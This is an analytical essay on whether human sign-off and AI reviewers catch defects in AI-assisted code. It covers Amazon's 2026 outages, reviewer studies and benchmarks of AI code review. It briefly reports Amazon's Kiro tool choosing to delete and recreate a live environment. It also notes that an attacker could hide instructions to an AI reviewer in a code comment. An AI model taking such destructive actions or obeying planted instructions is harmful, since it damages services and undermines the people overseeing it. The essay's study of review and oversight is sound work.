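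Requiring a human to sign off on a change can serve three purposes. The signer can catch a defect, for example by reading the refund code and noticing that it pays nothing on day 30. The author can be more careful, checking day 30 herself because she expects a senior colleague to look. The signature also records who approved the change, so that person can be held responsible later. A signer who never opens the file can still be held responsible, but the author will have less reason to be careful once she learns that the signer isn't reading her code.

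### The argument for a required signature

In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry of the business school's Accountable AI Lab recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience. Advice like this is common, and it rests on four premises:

1. The signer reads the change.
2. Reading it reveals the defect.
3. The signer can refuse without penalty.
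4. Accountability makes the signer read.

Each of these can be partly true, so it helps to write the argument as a product:

P(stop | defect) = P(read) × P(notice | read) × P(refuse | notice)

Suppose a signer reads 60% of changes properly, notices half of the defects in those, and holds back 90% of the changes where she noticed one. She stops 27% of defective changes. If fear of blame makes her read every change properly, she still notices only half of the defects, because accountability doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. She then stops 45% of defective changes and approves the other 55%.

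### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon attributed the failure to a software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site that week.

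Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, devoted the weekly retail technology meeting on March 10 to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the failures spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Treadwell said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The story spread quickly under headlines such as Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

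In its public rebuttal, Amazon said that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. It called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI false, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims. Roytburg cites the newspaper's report that it saw two versions of the briefing document and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. That person may have been correcting a mistake or removing something embarrassing.

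Amazon's explanation is a little awkward because it says the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon seems to mean that people will always make some mistakes, and that its systems should have contained this one.

Amazon reportedly tightened approval in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the reported rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. But the AI-specific sign-off rule, which Iwry and many others treat as fact, remains in dispute.

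Such a rule might not have prevented the incident with the wiki. By Amazon's account, there was no AI-written code to sign, so the rule would have applied only if the engineer had labeled a change based on the tool's advice "AI-assisted". Even then, the signer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date, and a junior engineer who had worked on that system the month before might have been more likely to know this than a senior one who hadn't.

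The signers would also have been busy. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that the rule would add work for a staff that had lost more than 30,000 people since October 2025. Several engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts caused their units to face more urgent incidents each day. Amazon denies that the cuts increased outages.

If the 90 days began in March, they ended in June. Amazon doesn't seem to have published any account of whether outages fell. A fall would be hard to interpret, because four serious incidents in a week is unusually bad, and an ordinary week would probably have followed even if Amazon had changed nothing. In October, Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a staff memo introduced by Terkowitz (2026), one of its most senior engineers. The memo says that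 throughput metrics, such as the number of code changes and reviews, have correlated well with the results Amazon cares about, but it also calls them "deeply flawed", and a count of signatures would have the same flaw.

### Signing without understanding

Developers admit that they don't always read what they approve. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers were mostly describing agents they directed themselves. A senior engineer who signs off on code from a colleague's agent has seen less of the work and knows less about what the colleague asked for.

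People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. The survey doesn't show how many defects the other half let through, and some of the code they didn't understand was presumably fine.

### What reviewers find when someone asks the right question

There is better evidence on whether reviewers find defects by reading code, because researchers have planted defects and counted how many reviewers found them. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 participants, mostly professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break.

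The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group only reviewed the code. Another was also told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The last two were told the same thing and given a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit this code and its flaws.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
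|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to focus on security raised detection from 12% to 54%, a very large effect for one sentence of instruction. Each reviewer had two flaws to find. The 33 uninstructed reviewers found 8 of a possible 66, and the 41 who got only the instruction found 44 of 82. Braz and colleagues report that detection became eight times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds rose from 8:58 to 44:38, a factor of 8.4, while the probability rose a bit more than fourfold.

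The uninstructed reviewers often explained that they had been thinking about something else, such as the code's structure. Three said that finding the weak password protection wasn't their job, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Requiring a signature wouldn't correct that assumption if reviewers signed only to confirm that the change may merge. It might even strengthen the assumption, since each signer can suppose that another covers security.

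Neither checklist produced a statistically significant further gain. But from the published estimates, the general checklist could have anywhere from halved to nearly quadrupled the odds of finding the logged password, so the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, so a reminder to check the method wouldn't have helped them.

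Older studies of checklists in formal code inspections also have mixed results. In one, students who used checklists found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no difference.

The instruction may have less effect in daily use. A participant who hears that researchers care about security can guess that there is something to find, but an engineer who sees the same reminder on every change will soon stop noticing it. The experiment also had no sound version of the code, so it doesn't show whether the instruction made reviewers object to good code more often. Even the reviewers who knew what to look for missed the logged password more often than they found it.

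### When the signer says no

A signer who notices a defect still has to delay the release, often despite a deadline. There is little direct evidence on what happens to software engineers who refuse to sign, but other fields have examples. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could keep the joints from sealing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A vice president in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

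McDonald did everything a signer should do according to the sign-off argument. The launch still went ahead after he refused because the procedure required the company's signature, which someone else could provide. A rule that "a senior engineer" must approve a change has the same gap. Suppose each of three senior engineers has an independent 50% chance of refusing a defective change, and the author can keep asking until one agrees. All three would refuse only one time in eight. In the other seven, the change would get through and the tool would record one proper signature.

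A company can close the gap by naming one person to sign off on each system and letting no one override a refusal until the author fixes the problem. It would also need to watch what happens to people who refuse, because if they get poor performance reviews for slowing things down, their colleagues will notice and may stop refusing.

### What accountability does to attention

Accountability sometimes makes people more careful with automated systems. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who knew they would answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

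The kind of accountability matters. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concluded that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they must explain their decision process to a well-informed person who wants accuracy. People who must answer only for the outcome, or who have already committed themselves, tend to put their effort into defending the decision. Sign-off rules usually hold the signer responsible for the outcome, and nobody asks how she decided unless something breaks.

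The threat is also rather weak. In the earlier example of a single reviewer, careful reading took 40 extra minutes and raised the chance of catching a defect by 50 percentage points, and one change in ten had a defect. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she reads carefully when

0.1 × 0.5 × q × L > 40

where q is the chance that someone traces an escaped defect to her signature, and L is what the blame would cost her in minutes. If q is one in ten, L must exceed 8,000 minutes, or more than three working weeks. A company can raise q by tracing every serious failure back to the approval, which takes work. Announcing harsher penalties is easier, but it also gives signers a reason to refuse sound changes or avoid signing at all, and a second signer thins the blame again.

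In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of respondents feared that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half admitted approving such code, though the two groups may not be the same people.

### Approval from outside the team

Some companies also require approval from a manager or a committee outside the team, often called a change advisory board. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a long-running research program on software delivery that is now part of Google. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used DORA's surveys to compare teams with different approval processes. External approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated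 with fewer failures, and organizations that required it were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

Delay could itself do damage by making releases larger. Suppose a team finishes 25 changes a week, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure. If the team releases them one at a time, engineers can trace a failure to a single change. If a board approves all 25 for release together on Fridays, the release has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of containing at least one bad change, and any of the 25 could be the cause of a failure.

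These are correlations from surveys, with the same weakness as the studies of review comments. Banks and hospitals may require external approval because their systems are old and fragile. If so, their changes would fail more often without it, and having the same failure rate as other organizations would mean the approval works. The slower delivery is harder to dismiss. DORA also recommends review by teammates, backed by automated tests, so its findings are evidence against approval by people far from the code, but much weaker evidence against approval by a senior colleague who works on the same system.

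### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Surgery has far better data on what happens when a check becomes compulsory. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist in hospitals in eight cities around the world. The surgical team stops before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, but Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across departments at two Norwegian hospitals, where complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

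In 2010, Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

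The Ontario result rules out a fall of nearly half in the odds of death, like the one in the first study, but its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about a fifth, so the checklist may have had some effect. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the likely reason for the result was that teams hadn't really used the checklist. The study didn't observe operations, so it couldn't test this. Ontario's patients also had a much lower death rate to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

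Leape's explanation fits a detail of the 2009 study. Even where the checklist seemed to save lives, observers saw teams complete all six of the safety steps they tracked in only 57% of operations, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, knowing the public would see the figures. They reported much higher rates but got much smaller benefits.

A code review checklist is easier to fake than a surgical one because nobody reviewing code has to say anything aloud in front of colleagues. An agent can tick every box when it submits the change, so the person signing off sees a form that is already complete.

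### Approving what an agent does

Developers also approve actions that agents ask to take while working. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and found that the most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

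Careful code reviewers did little better than other developers, at 61% compared with 67%, a difference well within chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely to approve without a close look, for six of the seven types.

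A quick approval can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless, and the survey covered developers' habits but not their mistakes. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to quickly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents preview what an action will affect and keep a log of it. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

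Such an approval can let through a destructive change, as happened at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers allowed the company's Kiro coding tool to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A service customers use to track costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access controls, not the AI tool, GeekWire reported. Afterward, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems. If Amazon's diagnosis is right, tighter permissions would have been a more reliable fix, because they work even when the person approving isn't paying attention.

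### Who can stop a release

Even a signer who finds few defects can be worth having. Someone must be able to stop a release, and a junior engineer with doubts will find that hard if a manager wants the feature out today. A rule requiring her signature gives her a reason to say no that isn't personal. The signature also records who approved the release and which version they approved, in case it fails. That is useful when an agent wrote the code, since an agent can't be fined or disciplined.

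The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. A chief executive isn't expected to check every invoice herself, but having to sign gives her a reason to set up controls that will, and she has the authority to do so.

Engineers who sign for code often lack that authority. Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A senior engineer who must approve 30 agent-written changes in one morning, and can't slow the agents down, is in that position. Her signature protects the company, as Schneier's hospital bracelets protect the hospital, but she takes the blame if the code fails.

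Having her sign for something specific she did would be fairer and probably more useful. A colleague can later check a statement like "I compared the refund code with the published policy for days 29, 30 and 31", and writing it makes her ask the question that would have exposed the bug.

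## AI reviewers and the independence of a second check

An engineer who has to approve 30 agent-written changes in one morning could have an AI reviewer read them first. The software typically costs a few dollars per change or less, and it doesn't get tired. But it makes her approval safer only if it finds defects that the author, the tests and she would all have missed, and the usual metrics for AI reviewers don't measure that.

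### How an AI reviewer reads a change

An AI reviewer usually starts when an author submits a change. A program gives a language model the changed lines, and the model can then open other files or search the project as needed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how ten models did this. About 75% of the models' steps were reading or searching, and only 8% ran any code. Finally, the model lists its findings, most severe first, and the review tool can post them as comments.

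In the refund example, an AI reviewer would read `if days < 30` and probably look at the code that calls the function. If the project contains the shop's refund policy, the reviewer can compare the code with it and report that the shop should also give refunds on day 30. If the policy is only on the shop's website, nothing in the project contradicts the code.

Some systems also decide whether a change may merge. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes one called CrossAudit. Rule-based checks run first, and a failed check blocks the change whatever the AI reviewer concludes. The reviewer, a model from a different company than the model that wrote the code, then grades each of its findings as blocking or advisory. Depending on the settings, a blocking finding either stops the change or goes to a person. A blocked change returns to the model that wrote it, for up to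 three rounds of revision by default.

### Comments posted, comments accepted, time saved

The number of comments an AI reviewer posts is the easiest metric to report. In the open-source conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, AI agents made 88,011 suggestions with replacement code, more than three times as many as people did. Since an agent can comment on any line with almost no effort, the count mostly reflects how readily it is configured to comment.

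Counting accepted comments may not show how many problems were repaired, though it seems better because a developer has to do something before a comment counts. At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that applying an edit, closing a comment thread and repairing the problem are three different outcomes. A developer can close a thread just to clear the screen. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines which of 54,791 comments by AI agents developers resolved, but if the log records only that a thread was closed, even a sample that large can't show whether the problem was repaired.

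Authors also accept comments that don't concern defects. Suppose one AI reviewer posts 100 comments and authors accept 70, of which 60 improve names and documentation and 10 fix defects. Another posts 20 comments and authors accept 10, all of which fix defects. The first has an acceptance rate of 70% and the second 50%, but both removed 10 defects, and the second wasted much less of the authors' time. Neither rate reflects how many defects the reviewer missed.

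Reports of time saved are mixed. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, found in an earlier 2026 survey that 29% of respondents thought reviews took longer with AI, while 24% reported saving time. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 changes at Beko, where changes took longer to close on average after the company introduced automated review. Even a real saving could be a problem if it came from people reading less. The vendor Qodo reports that 80% of changes get no human comments when AI review is on. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) set out to test that figure in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. The lack of human comments may mean that the AI reviewer had already made every useful comment or that people had stopped looking.

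### An experiment from 2024

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) showed how an AI reviewer can have a high acceptance rate without improving the result. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

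Developers who were given a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it listed, on average. They found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers who worked unaided. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers had added little. They also seem to have looked mainly at the lines GPT-4 had flagged, since their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. The extra issues GPT-4 contributed were mostly minor, and it missed serious ones, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

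Nobody saved a significant amount of time, even with the complete list, because developers still had to check each item against the code.

GPT-4 was given a single program and a one-sentence request, and it couldn't search a project or run code. Current agents can do both and find far more problems, so following their lists should do less harm. But the experiment also measured how people behave when they are shown where to look. Most newer studies test only the software, so they can't show whether that behavior has changed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's findings only after the human reviewer has submitted her own, so that she searches the whole change without knowing what the AI flagged.

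### What a second check adds

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. The two are *independent* if the second is just as likely to catch a defect that the first missed as one that it caught. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Suppose there are 100 defects and each check catches 60 of them. If the checks are independent, the second catches 24 of the 40 defects that the first missed, leaving 16 that both miss. If the second catches only 8 of those 40, both miss 32, twice as many.

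| Second check | Catches, of the 60 the first caught | Catches, of the 40 the first missed | Own detection rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 36 | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| Finds mostly the same defects | 52 | 8 | 60% | 32% |

A company that tested each check separately would measure 60% every time and couldn't tell the two cases apart. It has to run both checks on the same defects and count the ones that only the second check catches.

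An AI reviewer is likely to share an AI author's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family have the same architecture and training, so together they miss nearly as much as either one alone. It also points out that a reviewer without a separate specification can only check the code against itself. This second problem would remain even if a different company made the reviewer, because neither model would have access to the shop's promise of a refund on day 30. An agent that writes tests from the code, as in the refund example, has the same weakness.

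### A benchmark built from known bugs

Most tests of AI reviewers score them by how well their comments match what human reviewers wrote, which penalizes an AI for finding a bug that people missed. Yang and colleagues instead started from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 changes, each with one known bug, from 98 popular GitHub projects.

In about half of the cases, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the others, the bug got through review and someone reported it later. For each bug reported later, the researchers traced the fix back to the change that had last edited the faulty lines, and used a language model to discard changes that hadn't caused the bug. When they checked 40 bugs by hand, 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

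The AI reviewer receives the project as it was before the change, along with the change, its title and its description. The input does not mention that there is a bug. Three language models then vote on whether any of the reviewer's findings matches the known bug.

| Model | Caught by human review: found in top five | Escaped human review: found in top five | Both groups: found in first item | Findings per review |
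|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at an average cost of $2.97 and 9.8 minutes per review. The best result in February 2026 was 47.7%, by Opus 4.6. Much of the gain between the two models came with longer lists. The share of bugs found in the first item rose by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the first five items. Later models have probably improved on Opus 5's results.

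Longer lists matter because the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Every change in it has a known bug, and a finding counts only if it matches that bug. In 100 reviews, Opus 5 listed about 630 findings and identified the known bug in about 77 of the reviews. The other 550 or so findings could be unreported bugs, style remarks, or mistakes, and anyone who has to check them all needs to know which they are.

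The benchmark provides an estimate of how independent AI review is from human review. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, not far below its overall rate of 71.9%. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs, and together they and Opus 5 caught 82.1%. The 50% isn't a true detection rate, because the researchers sampled about equally from bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed, and the benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody ever noticed. The 64.2% is more informative, though it too covers only bugs that someone eventually found.

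When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug and 80.2% reported something about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug itself. The odds of identifying the bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines, and lower in large changes and in changes meant to fix another bug. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all six models approved a faulty condition because they relied on the false claim, made in both a code comment and the author's description, that it worked. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have looked, since it rested on the same claim.

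Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two private company codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Models could also have done better on the public projects because they had seen them, and perhaps the bug fixes, during training.

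### The price of false alarms

Dong's CrossAudit study measured false alarms, where a reviewer flags correct code. One model wrote short Python functions, and a model from another company reviewed them. Dong used hidden tests to identify which functions were correct, then kept 150 correct ones and 110 defective ones that had passed the visible tests. A single review flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight separate reviews together flagged 30.0% of them, but also 16.0% of the correct ones.

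If the eight readings had been independent and each had caught 10.7%, together they would have caught 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60%. They caught half that, because they tended to catch and miss the same functions.

Suppose a company used the eight readings on 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and blocked whatever they flagged. It would block 30 defective changes and 144 sound ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be justified. It would approve 70% of the defective changes and 84% of the sound ones, a ratio of 0.83. By the earlier definition of theater, such an approval carries some information, but much less than one from the better human group in that example, whose ratio was 0.42. The evaluation was hard because every defect had already got past some tests.

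Detection rates changed greatly with the prompt, and with the choice of model and which findings counted. When Dong added one sentence telling the model to look for what the visible tests don't cover, the number of defective functions flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct code seem to have risen too, though possibly by chance. Dong also tried a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code. Counting only blocking findings, it flagged 3.6% of defective functions, far fewer than the original reviewer. Counting any finding, it flagged 59.1%, far more than the original reviewer's 34.5%, but it also flagged 34.0% of correct functions. A vendor could therefore raise its product's detection rate by making it flag more code, and buyers would need the false alarm rate to notice.

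Many of the misses may have been impossible to catch from the information provided. The first three sets of models missed 57 defective functions in every reading, and two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task didn't settle what the right answer was. This is only suggestive, because one of the raters was the agent that had run the study.

### Models that review their own work

Models can often find mistakes in their own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical prover had shown to be vulnerable. When asked to look for security problems, the models recognized 70 of them (79%), though a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100% because every piece was vulnerable. Braz and colleagues similarly found that people caught far more security flaws when told to look for them.

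Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so the same code can behave differently. The models endorsed 83 of their own 262 faulty conversions (32%). The rate varied from 0% for several models to 100% for one, which sometimes described the difference between the two versions correctly and then concluded that nothing had changed. Many of the models were old or cheap, so the average is weak evidence about the best current ones. But because the rates varied so much, a company can't assume that its model reviews its own code well.

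In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review both their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
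|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude repaired more of Codex's failures than Codex itself did, but Codex broke more of Claude's drafts than it fixed. A company that added Codex as an independent reviewer of Claude would have shipped ten more failing programs than it would have without the review. The programs were solutions to self-contained puzzles. An instruction to leave working code alone might have prevented some of the damage. One of the 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the solution.

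Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how many more errors a second review catches. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and the researcher's records indicate that it also planted five errors in each. A first review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, a repeat review by that model caught 8, while a review by GPT-5.4 caught 29.

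That result may reflect GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than any benefit from using a different model, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The study may also have undercounted what Claude found, because the automatic matching compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English. Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing models when they combined three reviews of each change. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 53.6% of those they had missed, compared with 66.8% and 52.8% for reviews by three different models.

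A different kind of check may add more than a different model. In another of Dong's studies, a rule-based program written from a dataset's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty data items. An AI auditor caught 65, including 20 of the 48 the program missed.

| First check | Second check | Second check's own rate | Share of first check's misses it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Song) | Same model again | 25% at most | 9% |
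| Claude Opus 4.6 (Song) | GPT-5.4 | 43% | 31% |
| Rules from documentation (Dong) | AI auditor | 46% | 42% |
| Human review (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 64% |

The closer the values in the last two columns, the more independent the checks. The pairs with the closest values combined AI with something other than AI, but the tasks differ too much to treat the table as a ranking.

### Review agents in real projects

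Chowdhury and colleagues studied agent-written changes on GitHub that had review comments but no formal approval or rejection, and presented the results at a 2026 conference on mining software repositories. Maintainers merged 68.4% of the 1,176 changes that only people had commented on, compared with 45.2% of the 281 changes that only AI reviewers had commented on. They closed 98 of these 281 without merging them. In 59 of those 98, 30% or less of the comments contained keywords for important problems, such as crashes or security holes.

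The researchers conclude that noisy AI comments contribute to abandoned changes and that people should stay involved. Merge rates don't establish this conclusion, because they are as ambiguous here as in the earlier studies. For example, maintainers may have ignored some changes because they didn't want them, leaving only AI comments. The researchers scored comments only on closed changes, so we don't know whether comments on merged ones were any better. GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general-purpose reviewer, accounted for 36 of the 98 closed changes, more than any other tool. The data come from AIDev, and Agarwal and colleagues note that other studies of that dataset disagree about acceptance.

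A more direct test is whether review turns failing code into working code. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic fix 12 real GitHub issues and review each other's fixes. The author model then decided which findings to act on. Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. Four fixes passed the hidden tests both before and after review, and the other 36 failed both times.

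If the 36 failures were independent, zero repairs would make a true repair rate above about 8% unlikely. But they come from at most 12 issues, so the true rate could plausibly be 22% or more. The setup also gave review little chance to help. For nine of the issues, the models received only the title, and none of those runs passed. The reviewer had one turn, no tools and a tight length limit. The models had seen the same issues in earlier trials, and the tests can't detect useful comments about readability or security. Shakhabov rightly says that the result doesn't show that AI review is useless. It may mostly show that a reviewer model from another company can't supply a requirement that neither model was given.

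### The argument for replacing human inspection

In June 2026, Monperrus argued that agents should take over nearly all review. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost than people.
2. Having people review what agents write gives no real assurance and can't keep up with the volume.
3. The defects that human review adds are no longer worth its cost.

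Monperrus's main evidence for the first premise, about finding defects, is that agents can fix most issues in a well-known benchmark. But writing a fix that passes tests is a different task from noticing a fault in someone else's change. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which appeared four months later, supports the premise better. Even so, Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and people were better at spotting maintainability problems.

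The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Chen and Stratton found that review labor at 655 companies rose about as fast as the volume of code, so the average company hadn't given up on reading code. Monperrus could correctly reply that more hours of reading don't prove people catch more defects.

The third premise depends on how much a human reviewer adds after an AI has reviewed the change. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 5 missed about 28 of every 100 bugs, and human reviewers had caught about 10 of those 28. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one change in ten has a defect, an escaped defect takes 1,200 minutes to deal with, and a careful reading takes 50. The human reading then saves 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,200 = 12 minutes on average, much less than the 50 it takes. It would save time overall only if an escaped defect took more than about 80 hours to deal with.

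On these rough numbers, Monperrus is right about routine changes and right to keep human approval for high-risk ones, where a single defect can easily cost more than that. It is hard to know in advance which changes are high-risk. Meta has already begun to automate approval of changes it classifies as low-risk.

One objection Monperrus answers is that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect. He would require several independent agents to agree and train them to admit when they are unsure. But in Dong's study, 20 readings by three sets of models caught 48.2% of defective functions and wrongly flagged 36.0% of correct ones, so requiring agreement would block a lot of correct code.

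Another objection is that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. Monperrus would give security review to specialized models, which might help if they were trained on different examples.

An attacker could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a code comment. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this. Adding more agents may not help, since they would all read the same comment, and in the Selenium case an honest mistake was enough to mislead every model.

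Critics also say that only people can judge whether a change fits the system's design or is ethically acceptable. Monperrus replies that those decisions belong in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release, because ordinary review rarely addresses them. This argument is persuasive for large decisions but less so for small issues, such as an agent duplicating an existing function, which may be visible only in the change itself.

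### Who checks the AI reviewer

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about agents that check themselves. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Those manual reviews may not be deep, because 58% said reviewers understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

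Few organizations in the survey could tell whether the arrangement works. Only 22% track escaped defects, while 30% track the tokens their AI tools use and 24% track no review metrics.

The survey also found that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This protects authors from false alarms, but a person who checks only the flagged lines won't see defects the AI reviewer missed.

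## What security audits of AI-written code show about review

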